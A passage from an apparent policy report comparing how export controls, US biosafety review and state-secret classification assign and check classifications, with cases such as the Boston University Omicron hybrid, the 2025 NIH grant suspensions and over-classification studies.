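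State encourages this kind of caution. According to Miller & Chevalier, the request form "strongly" encourages applicants to treat an item as a munition until State has ruled, and State may increase the penalty for a company that doesn't if the item turns out to be one. Keysight now tells customers that it is treating select products as munitions while a jurisdiction request is pending. The developer is restricting its own products as a precaution, which is a natural response to a $6.6 million settlement. If State rules that the products are not munitions, customers will have faced the restrictions unnecessarily.

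The government can also be too cautious. FLIR's component was the first part of its kind that the government ruled was not a defence article. Officials upheld that ruling after learning the truth, so the earlier default was probably too strict for at least this product.

A ruling can take much longer than AUECO's 60 days. Keysight waited more than 12 weeks for its ruling and about five months more for the result of its appeal. FLIR waited 241 days, after five months of preliminary discussions. Both cases were contested, so these waits were probably longer than usual.

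GAO found that the part of BIS that reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. Officials at other agencies that review the applications told GAO that they couldn't easily get all the relevant information from BIS, and that they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger a dispute procedure in which BIS would share more. An exporter could mistake such a recommendation for a judgement that its product was dangerous.

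### Reporting one's own mistakes

Since officials see so few classifications, they depend heavily on exporters to report violations. A company that tells BIS it may have broken the rules, known as a voluntary self-disclosure, usually receives a lower penalty. For minor or technical violations, BIS has a fast track. The company sends a short account, can combine several violations in one quarterly submission, and receives a warning or a no-action letter within 60 days. For serious violations, BIS asks for a full account and recommends that the company review up to five years of exports.

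Until September 2024, the penalties for disclosed violations could be very small. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), which removed the guidelines' caps on these penalties, gives the example of a $100 million sale. The old guidelines capped the penalty at $125,000 if the company had disclosed the violation and officials didn't consider it egregious. The legal maximum per violation at the time was the greater of $364,992 and twice the transaction's value, which would be $200 million for the same sale.

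Suppose the sale earns the exporter a $10 million profit and the government would have refused a licence. Under the old cap, an exporter that disclosed the violation could keep almost 99 percent of that profit if officials accepted that its conduct was not egregious. With a $200 million fine, a 5 percent chance of getting caught would cancel out the expected profit of an exporter that kept quiet. But Keysight paid about 23 percent of its legal maximum. At that rate, the fine would be $46 million, and the chance of getting caught would have to be about 22 percent to cancel out the profit. Officials check so few exports that even the new penalties may not deter an exporter that expects to go unnoticed.

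The 2024 rule also lets BIS increase the penalty when a company finds a significant violation and deliberately decides not to disclose it. Previously, the company only lost the discount it would have received for disclosing. The increase applies only to violations the company has uncovered, so a company that never re-examines its classifications can't trigger it. That company is still liable if somebody else finds a mistake, but the rule gives it little reason to check its classifications.

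Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) reports that Teledyne FLIR, FLIR's successor, disclosed 19 alleged violations between 2017 and 2024. According to BIS, the company had undervalued parts that went into foreign-made cameras and had wrongly concluded that US rules didn't cover those cameras. Some of the parts contained components in 6A002.a.3.f, the class from the 2013 ruling. The company had classified those components correctly, but an accounting error led it to misjudge the status of the finished cameras.

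### Letters to a single company

Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter without waiting for it to ask or admit a mistake. This is the call-in power that Commerce used on Anthropic's models in June 2026, and McPherson (2022) traces it to section 744.21 of the export regulations. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the letters cite an unacceptable risk, such as the diversion of goods, and officials have used them more often in recent years. A letter can require a licence even if the company classified its product correctly.

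The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD received such letters in 2022 about certain AI chips. In October 2023 the government told Nvidia that new chip controls, originally due to take effect after 30 days, applied to it immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls Effective Immediately* (2023). In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip as a precaution, citing a risk that the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

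A letter is much faster than a new rule and can cover a product regulators didn't anticipate when they wrote the list. But it binds only the company that receives it, and because it is private, other exporters can't learn from it how the government would classify a similar product.

### A short-lived category for model weights

For a time, the Commerce list had an entry for AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide and added entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered the weights of certain advanced models, based on how much computing was used to train them. BIS limited it to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private.

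Developers would have applied this entry much as the converter's maker applies the one covering its product. A company knows how much computing it used, so it could have classified its model's weights without testing what the model could do. But for a model near the threshold, the classification could have depended on what the company counted, as it did for Heron.

Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. In its May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO noted that the rule was still in effect and found that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The entry for model weights was therefore still on the list, though unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in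 June 2026.

The half-withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule made it harder for exporters to classify chip sales correctly. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell certain advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were delivered elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied.

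The confusion had lasted about a year. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap, though the number is uncertain. An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because Commerce had already told it about the requirement by letter. An exporter without a letter had to interpret the regulations alone, and the authority that left the regulations unclear bears some of the blame for any resulting mistakes.

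Commerce removed the entry for model weights on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule that removed it also tightened a presumption for chip factories. A factory still classifies the chips it handles, but it must presume that certain advanced chips belong to a restricted class, 3A090.a, if the government has not approved or authorised their designer. The new rule gives the factory fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

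## Biosafety: the researcher proposes and reviewers confirm

American biologists, like exporters, make the first classification of their own work. But for most genetic experiments with disease-causing germs, a committee at the biologist's institution has to approve the classification before the work starts, so it can correct a mistake before then. Officials usually learn of an exporter's mistake after the goods have left, if at all.

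The system relies more on grant conditions than on law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory biosafety. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use and transfer certain germs and toxins. Outside that programme, federal rules mostly don't apply to privately funded research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, sets many of the rules by attaching them to its grants.

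### From risk group to biosafety level

Biologists use two scales, both running from 1 to 4. The risk group describes the germ. Group 1 germs don't make healthy adults ill, and group 2 germs cause disease that is rarely serious. Group 3 germs can kill, but treatment or prevention may be available. Group 4 germs can also kill, and treatment or prevention usually isn't available. The biosafety level describes the laboratory, including its equipment, ventilation and how people work in it. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels.

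Under the NIH Guidelines, which cover genetic engineering, the researcher starts from the germ's risk group and adjusts the containment level for the planned work, based on how the germ spreads, how much of it the laboratory will grow, whether the procedures create droplets, and what any genetic change might do. The containment level can therefore differ from the risk group. HIV, for example, belongs to group 3 because it causes a lethal disease, but laboratory workers are mainly at risk from needles, cuts and splashes, not from the air. The Guidelines therefore recommend different containment for different tasks.

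| Work with HIV | Containment |
|---|---|
| Handling infected blood and tissue samples | Level 2 |
| Growing research quantities or handling concentrated virus | Level 2 laboratory with level 3 practices and equipment |
| Working with industrial volumes | Level 3 |

Hospital laboratories do not need a level 3 facility to test HIV-positive blood, even though HIV is in risk group 3. The containment level can also be higher than the risk group. A laboratory may grow dengue virus, which is in group 2, at level 2, but the Guidelines recommend higher containment for infecting animals with it.

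The researcher then registers the project with the Institutional Biosafety Committee, which has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee makes its own assessment and can require a different level. Only a few kinds of experiment also need federal approval.

| Type of experiment | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Giving a germ a drug resistance it doesn't naturally acquire, if that could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the committee, before work starts |
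| Cloning genes for the most lethal toxins | NIH staff and the committee, before work starts |
| Most genetic work with germs in groups 2 to 4 | The committee, before work starts |
| Some lower-risk work | The committee, which the researcher notifies as work starts |
| Exempt work | Nobody, unless the institution has its own rule |

The researcher is the first to classify an experiment. If the researcher wrongly treats it as exempt, the committee may never hear of it, just as the Commerce Department gets no licence application for a product that its maker has wrongly classified as EAR99.

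Even for registered projects, one person may do much of the early checking. The minutes of an NIH committee covering the agency's own laboratories list 11 pathogen registrations that the biosafety officer had preliminarily approved since the previous meeting (NIH, 2025). The officer had also given preliminary approval to several genetic engineering projects, including one that uses a gene-carrying virus to study how mice handle iron. This seems a reasonable way to handle routine work, but it means that the full committee sometimes reviews a project after a colleague has already given it preliminary approval.

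Committees may also find it hard to stand up to the people they review. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites work by Basbug and colleagues showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements, which leads to inconsistent compliance. It also cites Gray and Silbey, who found that hierarchy, expertise and relationships within an organisation often determine whether compliance is real or only symbolic. Both findings are about following safety rules in general, and neither measures how often committees approve levels that are too low. They do suggest looking for such errors in the laboratories of an institution's most prominent scientists.

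In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposes to replace the Guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified germs. It also asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly when researchers are modifying the germ. That is a good question because a risk group describes the germ before the experiment.

The same draft would change which incidents institutions report. They must now immediately notify NIH of any overt exposure at level 2. Under the draft, reports from level 2 would mostly concern infections, escapes that could endanger the community, and incidents that call for certain treatments, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). Institutions would have less paperwork, but NIH would see fewer of the near misses that might reveal that a level was set too low.

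### A second label for research that could make germs more dangerous

A suitable biosafety level reduces the chance that a germ escapes, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should make the germ or publish instructions for making it. The US government has used a second label for that purpose, dual-use research of concern, which covers legitimate work whose results somebody could readily misuse to do serious harm.

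US policies from 2012 and 2014 applied the label "dual use research of concern" only to projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce one of seven effects, such as making a germ spread more easily. An investigator working with a listed agent had to tell the institution, whose review committee then decided whether the project qualified. The policies didn't cover dangerous experiments on viruses that weren't on the list.

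A 2017 policy, known as P3CO, added a federal review for work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that have been made more transmissible or more virulent and could cause a pandemic. The funding agency decided which proposals needed this review. If it "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create, transfer or use such a germ, it had to refer the proposal to its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS then gave a nonbinding recommendation on funding. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), which advises the government, found that the policy did not give investigators and institutions, who knew the most about the experiments, an adequate role in identifying such research.

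The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that HHS had reviewed only three proposals since 2017, all from NIH. GAO concluded that HHS couldn't tell whether such research was rare or agencies weren't recognising it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, GAO found that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" and left HHS without assurance that it was seeing every proposal it should.

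According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO mainly recommended a written standard for "reasonably anticipated". GAO also asked HHS to publish non-sensitive information about who does the reviews and what expertise they have.

The advisory board thought the definition was too narrow as well as too vague. It covered only germs that were likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board wanted to include moderately transmissible germs too. A clearer standard for "reasonably anticipated" would not have fixed this, because the definition would still have left out a germ that infects almost everyone but kills few of them.

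Federal reviewers can also hear about an experiment too late. In 2016, during an earlier funding pause for some of this research, NIH managers sent proposed coronavirus experiments in Wuhan to an internal committee that decided what counted as "gain-of-function" (research that gives a germ a new or stronger ability). U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how the committee cleared them. According to the group, which campaigns against such research, NIH learned from the grantee's progress report that the Chinese team had already built hybrid viruses, so the committee was reviewing what the team would do with them next.

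### The Boston University hybrid

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper on why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus causes milder disease. They had attached Omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, to an earlier strain. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the hybrid killed 80 percent of infected mice, while Omicron killed none. The team had worked at biosafety level 3, and nobody had sent the project for P3CO review. Newspapers around the world soon reported that researchers in Boston had created a deadlier virus.

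Whether the team had enhanced a virus depends on which parent strain the hybrid is compared with, and the definition did not specify one. The hybrid was much more lethal to these mice than Omicron, but the earlier strain killed all of them, so compared with that strain, the researchers had weakened a virus.

Experts disagreed about the case. Dr. Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity advisory board, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the work "certainly looks like it meets the criteria for P3CO review". But CBS News reports that FDA researchers had made similar hybrids from Omicron and the ancestral strain that summer to find mutations that weaken the virus, for use in vaccines. The FDA's internal committees approved the work, and it was not treated as P3CO research.

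Madad and the FDA's committees classified the same experiment differently, which is close to a natural test of whether reviewers agree. But this is only one pair of opinions, and Madad was commenting on a news story, while the committees presumably had the full proposal.

The university said the extra review didn't apply because it had paid for the experiments itself. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* quotes the university's explanation that federal grants had helped to develop the tools and platforms but "did not fund this research directly". The paper on the experiments had thanked NIH for its support. NIH (2022) wrote to the university about five grants, and Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, replied that the authors should not have cited three of them. She thought they had been right to cite the other two, which had paid for instruments.

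So an outside authority's right to review the experiment depended partly on an acknowledgements paragraph, even though the hybrid's danger had nothing to do with who funded it. An official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on infections, said that the institute should have heard about the work beforehand, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*. The team's director disagreed, but conceded that the guidelines weren't completely clear, calling it "a murky world", according to Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

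If this was an under-classification, it probably did little harm. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, called the experiments relatively low-risk because other variants had already displaced both parent strains. Some of the scientists who spoke to Zimmer and Mueller thought a full review would have approved the study anyway. But the same reasoning about funding would also have kept a much more dangerous hybrid away from federal reviewers.

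The government tried to clear up the confusion in 2024 with a single policy that gave investigators, institutions and funding agencies separate duties. That October, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days to discuss it. The participants, whose job was to apply the policy, supported its goals but said that key terms were undefined. Some said they didn't know how to apply it, and one worried that two institutions would make different decisions under the "same set of rules". The workshop didn't ask participants to classify the same projects independently, so it can't show how often they would have disagreed.

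They never had to, because the White House ordered the policy's replacement on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

### The 2025 suspensions

Executive Order 14292, signed on May 5, 2025, stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Research meets the order's definition if it seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist useful drugs, and "could result in significant societal consequences".

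The government first asked researchers to classify their own projects. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated June 18, NIH told every institution it funded to review its ongoing projects and report any that met the definition and that NIH had not already found. Institutions had 12 days, until June 30, and NIH would accept no requests for exceptions.

NIH was also searching its own grants, which led to the dispute. The director's office asked NIAID to identify projects that could fall under the definition. NIAID's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list.

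NIH suspended more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis (TB) and HIV and drew on reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. By the group's own count, at least 22 were for TB research, and they included nearly a dozen studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

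NIH defended the decision in a post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH said that NIAID's staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects were dangerous, when their task was to identify candidates for a precautionary, temporary pause. Final decisions would come under the new policy.

That position is coherent, since agencies often screen widely first and judge carefully later, and a junior office that quietly shortens the list can defeat the purpose. But the pause is easier to justify when it is short. Suppose that pausing a project costs society $100,000 a month and that wrongly letting a dangerous one continue costs $50 million. If a correct final decision comes after one month, the pause is worthwhile for any project with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. If the decision takes a year,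 the pause costs $1.2 million and that threshold rises to 2.4 percent.

The order gave the White House 120 days, until early September 2025, to produce the policy, but it didn't come out until late July 2026. The delay also annoyed people who wanted tighter rules. Britschgi (2025) reported in September that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backing away from its promises.

The critics mainly argued that the projects weren't dangerous. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended TB studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 for conferring resistance to treatment or helping a germ avoid detection. The group replied that these studies aimed to confront existing resistance. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of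 40 organisations that the stopped experiments included some that TB researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years.

Some TB experiments might still meet the first half of the definition. Researchers often find resistance genes by exposing bacteria to an antibiotic and studying the survivors, which leaves the laboratory with a resistant strain. The disagreement is about the second half, whether such a strain could have significant consequences for society when patients already carry similar ones. The older NIH Guidelines require the director's approval only for resistance that a germ isn't known to acquire naturally, but the order contains no such exception.

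The critics' word alone is not enough reason to count all 22 awards as over-classifications, because many of the organisations that signed the letter represent researchers who depend on such grants.

The judgement of NIAID's reviewers is better evidence, because they had expertise and less to gain. If they were right about nearly a dozen studies, roughly a quarter of the suspensions were mistaken. But nobody has published their reasons, so outsiders can't check the judgement of either the staff or the deputy director.

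### The July 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also creates a category of "potential" dangerous research, which agencies may fund only after an outside review. The policy has no list of germs, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move towards judging research by its possible consequences.

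A proposal passes through four sets of hands:

1. The principal investigator decides whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. The institution attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's answer is correct. If the project may be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts works with the investigator on an analysis of its risks and benefits.
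3. The funding agency reviews the attestations for every proposal it is considering, and looks for dangerous research that the investigator and institution missed.
4. A single review body for the whole government examines the potentially dangerous projects and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. The agency then decides on funding.

The policy calls the last of these an "independent third-party review body". Federal agencies set it up, and its members include officials as well as outside experts, so it is independent of the researcher but not of the government. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

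The hardest judgement is still about probability. Research is dangerous, and so banned, if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. It is potentially dangerous, but not banned, if it "could potentially" do so. The policy explains that relevant experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which rules out results that are possible but highly unlikely. This partly provides the standard that GAO asked for in 2023. But suppose experts give an experiment a 10 percent chance of making a bird flu virus spread more easily. That is surely non-trivial, but the policy gives no number for deciding whether it is also substantial, and so whether the experiment is reviewed or banned. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter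 regulation fear that the policy's vague wording could complicate the rules.

Investigators have reasons to declare too few projects and reasons to declare too many. Declaring a project means extra analysis, a wait of perhaps three months and possibly a refusal. If an investigator fails to declare one, both the investigator and the institution can lose their current federal funding and their eligibility for more for up to five years. The penalties can apply to investigators who fail to recognise dangerous research as well as to those who lie, so a nervous investigator may declare harmless projects as a precaution.

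A less scrupulous investigator would consider the chance of getting caught. The review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. This improves on a system that reviewed only the projects agencies referred to it, because the audits cover projects that researchers have called safe. However, the policy sets no minimum audit rate.

A laboratory that receives $500,000 a year in federal grants would lose $2.5 million from a five-year ban. If declaring a project would cost it $200,000 and auditors always recognise a false answer, they need to check at least 8 percent of negative attestations to make lying unprofitable. The expected penalty is $625,000 if they check 25 percent, but only $50,000 if they check 2 percent, in which case the laboratory would be better off lying.

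The policy partly closes the gap that the Boston case exposed. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must now evaluate all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main funding agency. But it reports privately funded projects only once a year, so an agency might still learn of a hybrid virus only after researchers had made it. The policy merely encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senator Rand Paul reported it to the Senate in September 2025.

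Purely computational work is also outside the ban, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A researcher may use software to design a new virus, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a White House group will monitor AI's use in biology in the meantime, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined a call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would add a check at the point where a design becomes a physical germ.

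NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects paused until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The body was due within 90 days, by October 18, 2026. One part of the policy requires the guidance within 120 days, by November 17, but another allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027. There seems to have been no news of NIH's guidance by early December, almost 17 months after the suspensions became public.

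## State secrecy: only officials may classify

American biologists make the first classification of their own experiments, and reviewers check it. But only an official with delegated authority can classify information as a state secret. Everyone who later writes about that information must apply the official's decision, even if they disagree. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the system under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, which was still in force in August 2026.

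### Original decisions and copies

An official's initial decision to classify information is called original classification. Under the White House's *EO 13526*, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, which excludes most private research.

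ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661 officials with this authority in 19 agencies.

| Level | Expected harm to national security | Officials authorised up to this level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage | 4 |
| Secret | Serious damage | 963 |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | 694 |

An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something is supposed to leave it unclassified. This is the opposite of precautionary designation, which NIH used when it suspended research grants in 2025.

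Most people with a security clearance can make derivative classifications. For example, an analyst who summarises a secret report marks the summary secret too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office has published no counts since, because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent.

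Those figures give about 840 derivative decisions for each original one, so people can copy a single wrong decision hundreds of times. Suppose 1 percent of the original decisions were wrong and people copied all of them equally often. Those 585 mistakes would lead to about 490,000 wrong markings in a year. A biosafety committee's mistake about one experiment usually doesn't carry over to other decisions.

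The copying depends on classification guides, in which officials list what is secret and at what level. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found faults in all but one. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying, or were so vague that they left much of the decision to the reader. At one agency with a satisfactory guide, none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed.

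Someone with authorised access who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it within the agency, then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Members of the public can't bring such a challenge, but they can ask an agency to declassify a document and eventually appeal to the same panel. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. Its declassification rulings bind every agency, and only the President can overturn them.

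### Guesses and measurements

The most quoted figures on over-classification are guesses. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, said that about half of classified information was wrongly classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, estimated that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. All three knew the system well, but each had seen a different part of it, and none had checked a sample of documents.

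In fiscal year 2024, the appeals panel ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and six in part and keeping seven secret. It therefore overruled the agency at least partly in 79 percent of cases. The panel's record can't show how often agencies are wrong overall, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal. The earlier invented example had a similar reversal rate of 80 percent, although the authority had got only 5 percent of its designations wrong.

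The documents were also old. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and another Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The panel mainly has to decide whether a document still needs protection. An official could have been right in 1961 to classify a report on Laos even if it no longer needed to be secret in 2024.

Appellants can wait for many years. The panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal year 2024 and had about 1,200 pending, which would take 86 years to decide at that pace. It also closed 44 appeals that were invalid or withdrawn, but received 34 new ones. The queue was still above 1,200 in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half of those cases reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline.

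Under new procedures that month, the panel's staff were to look for rulings that could settle several appeals at once, and to confirm that agencies had updated their guides. If this works, one reversal could correct thousands of derivative markings.

The panel heard only one formal challenge from an insider in fiscal year 2024, about information at the National Security Agency (NSA). It upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark individual portions more precisely. Many more people may disagree with markings without appealing.

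ISOO's inspections don't rely on appellants to choose the cases. In fiscal year 2024, its inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. But the most common fault was a missing list of sources, which doesn't mean a document was classified at the wrong level. The inspectors also check for over- and under-classification, but the report gives no separate rate for either. Four of the five agencies mainly used secrets created by other agencies, so the sample is weak evidence about the offices that create most secrets.

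The Defense Department's inspector general looked for over-classification more directly in an evaluation published in September 2013, with a follow-up in 2016. The 2013 evaluation found some instances but concluded that they had not concealed lawbreaking or prevented embarrassment. It also found that staff had misused markings that limit who may receive a document, which could needlessly restrict sharing. It didn't estimate how often the department as a whole over-classified.

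In the largest study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained software on nearly a million State Department diplomatic cables from the 1970s to predict whether officials had classified each one. The software used each cable's text, subject, sender, recipient and filing labels. A combination of seven algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives.

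This shows that officials were fairly consistent, but they could have been consistently wrong. If diplomats had needlessly classified every cable about fishing rights, the software would have learned to do the same and scored well. The researchers, who included the historian Matthew Connelly, found many examples of over-classification among the software's errors but gave no overall rate. They also knew of no controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what should be classified.

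The software had the most trouble with "Limited Official Use", a label without a proper definition that was used for sensitive but unclassified cables. Its results improved when the researchers left those cables out. Officials may have interpreted the label differently, which is also a risk with undefined terms in AI rules.

### Secrets that officials leave unmarked

Souza and colleagues also found under-classification. They examined unclassified cables that the software had rated as very likely to be secret. Hundreds were mislabeled in the database. The text of one, about Japanese sensitivity over American nuclear inspections, showed that it was originally confidential. Other cables had arrived as secret, but someone had sent them on as unclassified. Still others had never been classified, although experts with security clearances said they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One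 of these reported what a confidential informant had told diplomats in Cyprus about the kidnapping of the president's son.

These examples don't show how often cables were under-classified either, because the researchers chose to examine the most suspicious cables. Many of the errors were clerical, so a wrong label in the database doesn't mean the diplomat who wrote the cable misjudged it.

Reviewers later decided that 6.9 percent of the emails they examined from Hillary Clinton's private server contained classified information. Souza and colleagues argue that Clinton and her aides may have been just as expert as the reviewers, in which case the figure would measure disagreement between experts. The figure also leaves out the messages her staff had protected correctly on secure systems, and nobody has a comparable rate for the rest of the State Department.

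Under-classification is even harder to identify when the person responsible has authority to classify. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send the times of air strikes in Yemen hours before they took place. The information came from an email marked secret. Hegseth said he had decided the details didn't need classification, which he was entitled to do as an original classification authority. The inspector general faulted him for using his own phone and an unapproved app, and warned that this could have endangered American forces.

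### Are officials afraid of being punished?

Officials can face much heavier penalties for disclosing a secret than for creating an unnecessary one, and this is the usual explanation for over-classification. The invented official faced a similar imbalance, losing far more from a wrong clearance than from a needless delay. Disclosure can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. No comparable criminal law covers over-classification, but Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to discipline staff who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of the order. Agencies must also remove the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of error.

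Thomas Drake's case illustrates the difference. Drake, a senior NSA employee, faced up to 35 years in prison after prosecutors charged him in 2010 with keeping classified documents. Prosecutors dropped the original charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. J. William Leonard, a former ISOO director who advised the defence, thought that one of the documents should never have been classified and asked ISOO to seek discipline for the officials responsible. ISOO rejected his complaint.

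Fear of punishment is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Most people who classify documents are copying an earlier decision, and they would break the rules if they removed a marking they considered silly. Status also seems to matter. In 1974 the State Department created special designations for cables involving its most senior officials. President Nixon had complained that people used "top secret" so often that it had lost its value, and he wanted a more exclusive level.

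Some officials may also classify to hide misconduct, which the order forbids. Souza and colleagues found that the database was missing the text of 22 percent of secret cables, compared with 6.5 percent of less sensitive ones. Most of the gaps date from 1975 and 1976, when Henry Kissinger was secretary of state, and several coincide with his most controversial decisions. But some of the losses had technical causes, and the data can't show why anyone deleted the others.

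Secure systems are slow and awkward, so an official in a hurry has a reason to treat information as unclassified. This inconvenience may help explain why people who face severe penalties for disclosure still send sensitive messages through private channels.

Nobody seems to have tested the punishment theory by changing the penalties and measuring what happens. The share of diplomatic cables that were classified changed little between Kissinger's time and the first two years of President Carter, who had promised a more open foreign policy. This suggests that a president's wishes alone don't change much, but either fear of punishment or habit could explain why.

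Congress tried to change the incentives with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The law required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies' classification practices. It also allowed but didn't require agencies to consider accurate classification when giving staff cash awards.

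Later efforts have achieved little. The National Security Council began an overhaul of the rules in June 2022, but by the end of fiscal year 2024 it had produced no new policies, according to ISOO. A bipartisan Senate bill proposed stricter standards in 2024. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute was still calling for financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, and rewards for employees who successfully challenge a marking. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress but can't order changes, still treats over-classification as a priority in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

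### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Private research is the closer parallel to AI, because the government doesn't own it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers such research by making a whole subject secret by definition. Its category of "restricted data" includes all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials used in them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has removed from the category. No official has to classify a new idea, so on the government's reading, a weapon design that a physicist works out alone at home is already secret.

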